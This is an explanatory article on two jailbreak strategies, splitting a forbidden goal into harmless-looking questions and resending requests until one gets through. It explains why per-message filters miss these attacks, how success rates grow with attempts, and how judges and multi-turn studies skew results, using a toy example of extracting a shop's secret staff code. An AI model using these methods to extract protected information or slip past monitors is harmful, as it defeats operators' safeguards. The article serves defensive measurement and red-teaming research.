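# Socratic questioning and scattershot prompting: how well safety checks catch split-up and repeated requests to language models

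## What the two strategies are and where their names come from

Socratic questioning and scattershot prompting are two strategies for drawing restricted content out of a large language model, the kind of program behind chat services such as ChatGPT. In Socratic questioning, a user approaches a forbidden goal through a series of questions that each look harmless. In scattershot prompting, a user sends the same request, or variations on it, many times until one attempt works. Neither takes any programming skill. Both are jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. People jailbreak models to do harm or as part of red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, or at least without malice, to find its weaknesses.

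Defenders care about these strategies because many safeguards look at one message at a time. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2025) criticised researchers for testing existing defences only on single-turn attacks, which they said do not reflect how real attacks work. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. An attacker can spread their intention over several turns so that no single message reveals it.

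### The safeguards around a chat model

The innermost safeguard is in the model itself. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it on example conversations that show the wanted behaviour (supervised fine-tuning), and then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training produces refusals, which are tendencies rather than fixed rules. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. When a request looks forbidden, training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely but seldom certain.

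Developers then put filters, called guardrails, around the model. An input filter examines the user's message before the model answers it, and an output filter examines the reply before the user gets it. Some filters are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to score a text for harm. Others are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Many of these filters are per-message checks, which judge one message or reply without the rest of the conversation.

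As a harmless example of such a check, suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, the shop tells the assistant to help customers and keep a four-digit staff code secret. The shop also adds an output filter that blocks any reply containing those four digits. If a customer asks for the code outright, the model will probably refuse, and if it does give the code, the filter blocks the reply. The filter takes very little computation, and few checks would work better against a reply that simply states the code.

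Now suppose a customer tries Socratic questioning, asking whether the code is even, whether it is above 5,000, and so on. If the assistant answers, each reply is just yes or no. There are 10,000 possible codes, and a well-chosen question rules out about half of those remaining, so fourteen truthful answers are always enough (thirteen can distinguish only 2^13 = 8,192 codes, while fourteen can distinguish 16,384). No message in the conversation contains the code, so the output filter correctly passes all fourteen replies, but the customer still learns it.

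The shop could tighten the filter to block any question that mentions the code, but that would also turn away the employee who wants to know whether the code has expired or how many digits to type. The fourth question in the customer's series may be word for word the same as a colleague's innocent question, and a check that judges only that message cannot tell them apart. Researchers use the term "decomposition attack" for splitting a harmful goal into sub-requests that each pass a check. Some have argued formally that harmless parts can make up a forbidden whole no matter what check is used.

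In scattershot prompting, the customer asks for the code in plain words, gets a refusal, and asks again, perhaps in a new chat window. Each request puts the whole offence openly before the check. But the model occasionally slips, and the filter has gaps (it searches for digits, so a reply that spells the code out in words would pass). The customer succeeds when a slip and a gap coincide, which becomes more likely with more attempts. A per-message check doesn't count attempts, so it treats the three-hundredth request exactly as it treated the first. Researchers use the term "repeated sampling" for drawing many answers and keeping any that succeeds.

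To catch the yes-or-no questions, the shop needs a conversation-level monitor, which evaluates all the messages in a conversation so far together. This monitor may be of little use against someone who opens a new conversation for every attempt, so the shop also needs a stateful defence, which keeps a record across conversations, for instance for each account.

The stand-in resembles tasks that researchers have set. Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome spend two hours each attacking a small Italian-English model. One of the nine tasks was to make the model reveal a word that its system prompt instructed it to keep secret. The students produced 1,364 conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts in each, so most of the attacks were far shorter than fourteen questions.

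### How testers keep score

To measure how well an attack or a safeguard works, a judge has to decide what counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and a lenient one can give the same model a very different score from a strict one. For the shop, a rule that checks whether the reply contains the four digits is almost enough, but someone must still decide how to count a reply with three of the digits, or a conversation from which the customer could work out the code without reading it. Most tests have no such string to search for, and the criterion depends on the application. *Automated adversarial red-teaming for evaluating robustness in LLM-based recommender systems* notes that work on general-purpose models judges attacks by whether they provoke policy violations. It uses the distortion of rankings instead, because a recommender can fail without saying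 anything offensive.

The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which at least one permitted attempt is judged successful, so it depends on how many attempts the tester permits. If a tester sets up 50 shops, each with its own code, and allows ten attempts at each, there are 500 replies. Suppose 30 of them leak a code, and those leaks involve 20 of the shops. The attack success rate is then 20 out of 50, or 40%, while the model failed on 6% of attempts. Both numbers are accurate, but readers can't compare either with a number from elsewhere unless they know how many attempts the tester allowed.

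Two more measures describe the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Suppose the shop's assistant has 10,000 ordinary conversations in a week and 20 in which someone is trying to get the code. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 18 of the 20. It also flags 100 ordinary customers, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Because attacks are rare in most real traffic, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

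A false-positive rate can also be measured per message or per conversation, and the two figures are not interchangeable. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations (1 − 0.99^20).

### The interview study behind the names

Both names come from research on people rather than on models. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who made chatbots misbehave in their spare time, to learn what they thought they were doing. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT had made a language model available to anyone with a browser. Formal red teams for language models barely existed then.

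The researchers used grounded theory, a qualitative method of building an account from the material instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They first contacted the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee whom else to talk to. They stopped when further interviews no longer changed their categories much. The interviewees included security testers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. After the first interview, the researchers also began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made the conversation much more productive. They marked more than 2,000 passages from 1,603 minutes of video with 265 different tags, then grouped the tags.

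The activity had no settled name. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others suggested alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" because the participants said they tested limits by hand, without malice, and borrowed a lot from one another. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview.

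The resulting taxonomy has five categories, 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Here, a strategy is a general approach, with some sense of when and why to use it, and a technique is a concrete thing to try.

| Category | What the attacker works on | Strategies | Techniques listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The form of the text | Code and encode; prompt injection; stylizing | 15 |
| Rhetoric | Moves that might persuade a person | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 5 |
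| Possible worlds | An imagined setting with other rules | Emulations; world building | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | Existing genres, stories and characters | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | 7 |
| Stratagems | The way one uses the model | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 |

The study only records what people tried. It mostly leaves out how many participants used each technique, because in exploratory work a method counts even if only one practitioner uses it. So it gives no success rates and no ranking. Its sample also leans towards enthusiasts with a public record of getting results. One participant, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, could not think of a failed attempt, but that answer reflects the models of early 2023 more than later ones.

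According to the study, published in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025, techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. Developers keep updating their models, partly because red teamers publish what they find, so a prompt that works today may well fail next week. By the time the study appeared, many of the techniques that participants had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. One participant guessed that attacks based on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would last longer than blunt commands to ignore instructions.

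The claim that strategies outlast techniques is plausible, but nobody in the study measured how long either lasts. It rests on the impressions of people who watched tricks stop working, and the same authors expected many of their strategies to be outdated by publication too. Strategies still seem likely to last longer, because a developer can train a model against a particular phrasing, whereas "ask in small steps" and "ask again" are not phrasings. For a defender, this suggests that a list of known bad prompts will go out of date quickly, and that watching for the pattern of behaviour will stay useful for longer.

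### What the names meant, and what they mean now

In the study, "Socratic questioning" means that the attacker poses as neutral and somewhat naive and alludes to a group of people through nationality, religious symbols, places or social position, without using any slur. The attacker wants to expose bias by seeing whether the model fills in a prejudice from its training data, and one question may be enough. The two techniques under this heading are called "identity characteristics" and "social hierarchies". The term is now used for splitting up a request, which is not part of its meaning in the study.

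The study also covers the gradual build-up of requests, which it calls "escalating" and lists as one of three techniques in the neighbouring strategy, persuasion and manipulation. The attacker gets the model to go along with a very small part of the argument, then asks for slightly more at every turn. One participant described starting with an ordinary business question and escalating from there. According to the study, later research calls this the foot-in-the-door technique.

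The authors coined the names of strategies during their analysis, while the names of techniques mostly came from participants. "Socratic questioning" and "scattershot" are names of strategies, so they are the researchers' labels, and there is no evidence that the people interviewed used either. Both labels already appear in the table of the November 2023 preprint, *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, with the same narrow meaning for "Socratic questioning".

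The meaning of "scattershot" has changed much less. In the study, it covers three techniques. The attacker can regenerate a reply, start a new session, or change the temperature, usually by raising it. A new session, called a "clean slate" in the study, removes earlier messages that would otherwise stay in the model's context and influence its replies.

Temperature is a setting that controls how far the draw of the next token strays from the likeliest candidates. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

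p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. A higher T flattens the differences between candidates. Take only two of them, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, with odds of 99 to 1 at T = 1. At T = 2 the odds shrink to the square root of 99, about 10 to 1, and the unlikely opening turns up in roughly one draw in eleven instead of one in a hundred. At T = 0.5 the odds become 99 squared, or 9,801 to 1. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and an opening is not yet an answer, so the numbers only show the direction. A high temperature also makes text less coherent, which limits how far anyone can usefully push it.

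One of the interviewees criticized how people count such draws. He said they regenerate a reply a hundred times, get toxic output twelve times, and announce that the model is 12% toxic, when they have measured a failure rate per attempt for one prompt. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a later account that draws on the study, makes the more modest claim that a single failure shows a failure is possible, and says that red teaming does not try to quantify security at all. It also describes testers who sense that a refusal is coming and start a fresh session, or who keep varying a request slightly until it gets through. NVIDIA suggests that a failure after one sentence is often more worrying than one after elaborate manipulation. That seems right for offensive language, since someone who spent twenty turns goading the model is unlikely to be shocked by the result. Inie and colleagues point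 out that sensitive information is different, because a code that leaks on the twentieth turn has still been exposed.

Practitioners have since given "Socratic questioning" at least two new meanings. The data company Innodata published its *LLM Jailbreaking Taxonomy* in July 2024 to describe how it trains its red teamers. The taxonomy lists the term under "Rhetoric", the same category as in the study, but defines it as the user getting the model to ask questions that lead towards the restricted subject. Innodata lists gradual steering by the user separately, as "Conversational Coercion", and has no entry for scattershot. Its *Jailbreaking Taxonomy* (2025) still lists both Socratic questioning and Conversational Coercion. In *Jailbreaking LLMs*, an undated guide on the website of the testing company promptfoo, Webster defines the method as the user asking a series of innocent-seeming questions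 that build on each other, each reasonable in isolation.

Both versions have some claim to the name. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), which sets out a plan for an AI tutor, explains that Socratic questioning in teaching means guiding someone to discover knowledge through a series of questions instead of handing over the answer. Innodata's version keeps that arrangement, with the model as the teacher. Webster's version reverses the roles, so the one asking is the one who does not know. It still uses a series of questions, which the original study did not require.

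Not all academic authors have followed this usage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection (attacks that slip an attacker's instructions into the text a model works on), returns to the interview study and sorts its entries. It classes "Socratic questioning" as a choice of topic to expose bias, and "scattershot" as a search method, meaning a way to find a prompt that works rather than to build one. The second label is useful because it explains why scattershot prompting can be combined with any other technique. An attacker can always resend a prompt, however it was written.

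Sorokoletova and colleagues use neither name. Their taxonomy of 50 techniques puts decomposition under "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment" and insisting on the same instruction until the model complies under "Persuasion". Insisting within one conversation resembles scattershot prompting, but the earlier refusals remain in the conversation, whereas a fresh session starts without them.

From here on, "Socratic questioning" means approaching a restricted goal through a series of questions that each look harmless, which is the meaning closest to Webster's. It includes what Inie and colleagues call escalating, as long as each step looks harmless, and excludes their probing for bias. "Scattershot prompting" means sending the same or varied requests many times until one answer gets through. This definition is also slightly wider than the study's, which classes rewording a request with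 synonyms as "stylizing". Most experiments relevant to either strategy use neither name and report their results under decomposition attacks and repeated sampling.

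## Asking again: how the chance of a failure grows with the number of attempts

Scattershot prompting works because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. Suppose the shop's assistant leaks its four-digit code on one request in a hundred. A tester who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal and may report that the code is safe, but a customer who keeps asking all afternoon is much more likely to get the code.

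The easiest way to calculate those odds is to start with the chance that every attempt fails. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the probability that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K. What remains is the probability of at least one success:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

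In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of at least one failure when the model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt (p = 0.01). That overall chance is about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400, although the model is as reliable on the last request as on the first.

For small p, an attacker needs roughly 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success, which is 69 attempts at p = 1% and 693 at p = 0.1%. So if a developer makes leaks ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. That helps a lot against someone typing by hand and much less against someone running a script. The chance of at least one leak is also the same whether one customer asks 90 times or 90 customers ask once each.

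### Some requests are harder than others

Measured success rates usually grow more slowly than this formula predicts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. The success rates, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, were 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

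This is probably because the targets differed in difficulty. An average success rate of 4.7% can include some targets on which attempts succeed half the time and others on which they almost never do. The easy targets usually fail within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly made on the hard ones. For a given average, variation in p can only lower the success rate at larger K, because (1 − p)^K is a convex function of p. A tester who puts an average into the formula will therefore tend to overestimate the risk from repetition.

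Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. They assume that each request has its own p, which stays fixed from attempt to attempt, and that across requests p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

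and mean α / (α + β). The smaller α is, the more the requests crowd towards p = 0, where they are very hard to break. Averaging (1 − p)^K over this distribution gives the expected success rate:

Expected rate at K attempts = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + K)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + K)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

With α = 1 and β = 99, the average p is again 1%, but half of all requests have a p below 0.7%. Most of the gamma functions cancel, so the average chance of at least one failure in K attempts is 1 − 99/(99 + K), or K/(99 + K).

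| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | p varies around an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 91% |

The two cases would look almost the same in a test that stopped at ten attempts per request. But to break 99% of requests, an attacker would need 459 attempts per request in the uniform case and 9,801 in the varied one.

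An attacker or a tester also learns from refusals. Under this model, if a request drawn from this distribution is refused 100 times in a row, its expected p falls from 1% to 0.5%, because a long run of refusals is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request a thousand times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues wanted to predict the result from fewer attempts. When K is large, their formula simplifies to

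Expected rate at K attempts ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. Each doubling of K multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 2^(−α). With α = 1, that share halves. With α = 0.31, one of the values they measured, 81% of it survives each doubling. In one passage Feng and colleagues write that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but their formulas imply the opposite.

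To make a prediction, they try every request n times and count the successes. They then find the α and β under which those counts would be likeliest, allowing for the luck in small samples. Finally, they extrapolate from the rate they have measured:

Predicted rate at K = 1 − (1 − measured rate at n) × (n / K)^α

They checked this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges made 12 combinations. They collected 10,000 attempts for each request in each combination, enough to know the true success rate at 1,000 attempts. Then they predicted that rate from only 100 attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

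A simpler method, which takes the share of successes in the sample as the request's true p, was off by 12.04 points. It counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000. Any set of hard requests will contain many like this.

Very small samples were sometimes enough for an accurate prediction. In one combination, ten attempts per request gave a prediction of 93.05% for fifty attempts. The measured figure was 93.3%, and the simpler method predicted 70.57%. Feng and colleagues also simulated how best to divide a fixed total of 10,000 answers among requests. The estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests, so a tester with plenty of requests gains more from adding new ones than from repeating old ones.

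The same data show why a single attempt is a poor basis for ranking attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters the text was at first less successful than one that uses a specially trained model, but it overtook that method by the fifteenth attempt. By 1,000 attempts, the random method had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the other on 75.2%, according to one of the judges. The ranking of defences could presumably also change with the number of attempts.

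The predictions were more often too low than too high, so a defender relying on them would more often underestimate the risk than overestimate it. The worst of the 12 predictions was 82.5%, against a measured 88.6%. The Beta curve passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The study also used only one set of requests, and its budget did not cover the most expensive frontier models.

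A more basic problem is that, under a Beta distribution, every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some requests may never succeed, for instance because a filter always blocks them. They derive an extension in which a share π of requests has no chance of succeeding (p = 0), so the success rate levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase.

Opus 4.5's results look more like this. A plain Beta curve that matches the rates at one and ten attempts would reach roughly 85% at a hundred, well above the reported 63%. But suppose that no attempt could succeed against 37% of targets, and that each attempt against the others had a 7.5% chance of success. The rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would also fit these three figures, so they can't establish that this is what happened. They also can't show whether an attacker's success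 rate after a thousand attempts would still be near 63% or much higher.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside a model. Anthropic's cards now include some results by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In prompt injection the hostile text usually reaches the model through a web page or an email, whereas in a jailbreak the user writes it, but repeated attempts raise the chance of a failure in the same way for both.

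In February 2026, VentureBeat reported two results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance, it would take only eight to reach 79%, so difficulty must have varied a lot here too.

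Few other developers publish anything comparable. VentureBeat later compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test, and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave only a single score for GPT-5.5, which isn't enough to work out how fast the risk grows. Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

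The most recent figures are much lower. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a uniform p, the two Claude models would have reached about 3.0% and 7.2% at 15 attempts. The slowdown is already visible at 15 attempts, but the risk still grew about tenfold, and these figures don't show what happens at 100.

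The difference between that 2.0% and the 63% for Opus 4.5 can't be credited entirely to the model, because the number of attempts and the tests also differ. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one that Claude models had almost saturated. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is safer because it uses the same test for both, although it comes from the company that makes them.

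The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That is a good result, but if the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Safeguards outside the model provide some of the protection. In a test without them, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% against Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

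### How repetition magnifies a judge's mistakes

All these rates depend on the judge, and the judge has to assess every additional answer. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests from a standard set to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each request without changing its wording. They set the temperature to 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They then scored the answers in several ways.

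| Judge | Requests broken with one answer | Requests broken with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Model judge (Qwen3-30B) | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

The keyword rule looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. Some answers it counted were incoherent text containing words from the request. If the shop tested its assistant this way, a garbled paragraph about staff and codes would count as a leak. The model judge gives refusals a zero. It scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are, and counts an average above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a success.

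The manual review relied on one author's judgement, without written criteria, so the 42% is only a rough estimate. Still, the reviewer mostly agreed with the model judge on the cases that judge had counted as successes, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that training had made harmful answers improbable but not impossible. They ran the experiment once, and the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

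A judge that seems accurate on single answers may be useless for scoring repeated attempts, because its errors add up over many answers, just as a per-message check's false alarms add up over a long conversation. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, a tester who collects 50 answers per request would report an attack success rate of about 39.5% for a model that never produced anything harmful. At 100 answers, the rate would be 63%. To keep false successes below 5% of requests at 100 answers, the judge could misjudge only about one harmless answer in 2,000.

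The problem can get worse when testers keep only the highest-scoring answer, because answers that the judge overrates are likely to score highest. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data and kept the best of four answers. Keyword matching gave this method a success rate of 96.0% across three models, the highest of the eight methods they tried. The model judge gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the selected answers from one model and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

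Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks, even with the same judge. On the same model, one attack scored 32% with a single answer per request, and another scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five answers, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they had also changed how the second attack searched, so the number of answers does not explain all of the change. They recommend comparing an attack with the plain request, asked the same number of times. Otherwise, testers may credit a clever prompt with successes that came from asking again.

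### Counting only attacks that work every time

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a much stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if all k repetitions produce a verdict of harmful. If the repetitions are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p^k, which shrinks as k grows. A prompt that works 90% of the time is practically certain to work at least once in ten attempts, but it has only a 35% chance of working all ten times.

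The researchers tested four published attack methods on open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. The most successful attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

Most of the jailbreaks' apparent unreliability came from the judge. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, so that the same answer always received the same verdict, the drop disappeared. One attack's success rate over ten verdicts was 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0 and 86% at temperature 0. In these tests, the stricter count mainly removed noise from the scoring. A judge at temperature 0 is consistent, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

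The right count depends on what the tester wants to know. For a secret such as the shop's code, one leak is enough, so the shop should ask whether any attempt works. The stricter count is better for judging whether a prompt posted online will work for people who copy it, or whether another laboratory can reproduce a result. Testers can also combine the two by counting a request as broken if any answer is harmful, but accepting an answer as harmful only after the judge has flagged it twice. If the errors were independent, this would cut a 1% error rate to 0.01%, and false successes over 100 answers would fall from 63% of requests to about 1%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a judge that mislabels an answer once is likely to mislabel it again.

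### When a repeat is not a fresh attempt

The basic formula fails when attempts are not independent, often because of an input filter. Many filters are deterministic, meaning they always give the same text the same verdict, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked message.

Suppose the shop's input filter lets through one wording in ten, and the assistant then leaks the code on 10% of the requests that reach it. Any new wording has a 1% chance of working. A customer who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting the code if the results are independent. A customer who picks one wording and sends it 100 times has a chance of just under 10%, because nine times out of ten the filter blocks every copy. This is one way the unbreakable requests in Feng and colleagues' extension can arise. A developer who tests a filter only with identical repeats will therefore overestimate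 its protection against people who rephrase. An output filter doesn't impose the same limit, since the model can write a different reply each time.

On Anthropic's commercial interface, sending the same prompt again could produce a new answer even with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model deterministic by having it choose the likeliest token at every step. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two models at this setting. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

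Attackers can also learn from earlier refusals to make later attempts more likely to succeed, in which case a formula with a constant p underestimates the risk. Repeated requests within one conversation aren't independent either, because the model's input includes its earlier replies, and researchers have had to test separately whether long conversations do more than add attempts. Operators can limit K. If the shop closed an account after ten flagged requests, a customer with a 1% chance per request would have just under a 10% chance of getting the code from that account.

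## Does a long conversation add anything beyond extra attempts?

By the summer of 2024, the developers of some language model defences had reported that automated single-turn attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human testers attack four defences in conversations of any length. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the forbidden requests against three of the four.

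All four defences protected the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the testers tried 240 requests from HarmBench. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as successful if any of the six attacks worked. For the fourth, CYGNET, they quoted its developers' figure.

| Defence | Human testers, any number of turns | Automated attacks, one turn |
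|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) |

About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. That doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary, because no comparable group of people was limited to one turn. Li and colleagues suggest this comparison as future work.

The human testers also had other advantages. Up to three people could try each request, for 30 minutes each, with no limit on messages and a choice of three temperature settings. Some testers described returning to an earlier point or starting over when a defence had made a conversation useless. The published conversations average 5.4 prompts each, but they include only successful attempts, and the total number of attempts is unknown. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison with automated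 attacks.

### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the conversation itself makes the model less likely to refuse. After ten friendly turns about shift patterns and staff discounts, the shop's assistant might treat a question about the staff code as another routine question. The other explanation is that ten turns give the attacker ten attempts, and the attacker can use each refusal as a hint about what to change.

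If each turn is only another attempt, a tester can estimate the risk of a long conversation by repeating single-turn requests, and the shop can reduce that risk by limiting how many requests a customer can make. But if the earlier conversation makes the model more likely to comply, single-turn tests will miss this effect no matter how many the tester runs.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides some evidence from inside the models that context has an effect. The researchers took harmful replies that models had given at the end of gradually escalating conversations. They kept each reply the same but varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. When the model received the whole conversation, its internal representation of the reply was closer to its representations of harmless text than to those of harmful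 text. Extra attempts can't explain this, since the reply never changed. But a shift in representation is not a measured change in how often the model refuses, and the researchers offer it only as a possible explanation.

A milder test had a much smaller effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one harmless question on the same topic, and the model's answer to it, before each harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal switched on for 93.0% of the requests sent alone and 89.5% of those sent after the harmless exchange. One exchange adds very little context, so ten might still have a much larger effect.

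Counting failures at different conversation lengths doesn't settle the question either. In *SAGE* (2025), the overall failure rate rose from 5.7% to 6.7% and then 7.9% as the turn limit rose from five to six and then seven. *SAGE* mentions both explanations, that context makes the model vulnerable and that longer attacks have more opportunities. The increase is close to what extra opportunities alone would produce. If every turn had the same independent chance of a failure, a rate of 5.7% over five turns would imply 6.8% over six and 7.9% over seven.

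The match is partly luck, because the formula doesn't fit individual models well. The Phi-3 family rose from 6.6% to 11.5%, while the formula predicts 9.1%. GPT-4o rose from 5.5% to 6.2%, while the formula predicts 7.6%. Context may have helped the attacker against Phi-3 and the defender with GPT-4o, or the differences may be noise.

### Were the budgets equal?

Yang and colleagues argue for the extra-chances explanation in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025). Using StrongREJECT, a test set of forbidden requests with its own scoring method, they concluded that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks. Their conclusion is about overall success rates, so even if it is right, the two kinds of attack could succeed on different requests. A developer who fixes the weaknesses that resampling exposes might therefore leave others open.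 The result also might not apply to attacks by skilled people like Li and colleagues' testers.

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025), published a month earlier, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 86% of the time with up to five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt and suggests that long exchanges weaken a model's defences.

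However, the multi-turn attacker could send up to five messages and the single-turn attacker only one. Five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5), slightly more often than the conversation did. If some requests were much harder than others, five fresh attempts would have succeeded less than 88% of the time, and the conversation itself may have helped. The study did not test five fresh attempts, so its 51-point gap doesn't show whether the conversation added anything beyond the extra attempts.

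The scoring also favoured longer attacks. GPT-4o mini judged the replies, and nobody reviewed them by hand on a large scale. In a longer attack it judged up to five replies instead of one, so it had more chances to count a harmless reply as a success.

Larger gaps are harder to explain by repetition alone. *TRACE* (2026) reports success rates for three small open models under seven multi-turn attacks and two single-turn ones. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the multi-turn rates ranged from 25% to 95%, and the single-turn rates were 7.0% and 5.8%. Ten independent repeats of the better single-turn attack would succeed at most 52% of the time, well short of 95%. But at least five of the multi-turn attacks also used a larger model to adapt their messages to each reply. These attacks may have succeeded more often because that model wrote better requests or learned from refusals, without the conversation making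 the target weaker.

*TRACE* counts an attack as successful if any turn succeeds. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that this gives a multi-turn attacker with a budget of N turns about as many chances as a single-turn attacker with N tries. A fair comparison therefore gives the single-turn attacker N tries. Suppose a single request gets the shop's code 5% of the time and ten fresh requests get it 40% of the time. A ten-turn attack that gets it 35% of the time succeeds seven times as often as a single request, but less often than ten fresh requests.

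*SEMA-Auto* scores only the final turn so that every attack has one chance to count, although a multi-turn attacker still gets more messages to prepare with. This scoring also misses real failures. If the assistant reveals the code on turn three and refuses on turn ten, final-turn scoring records no success, even though the customer has the code.

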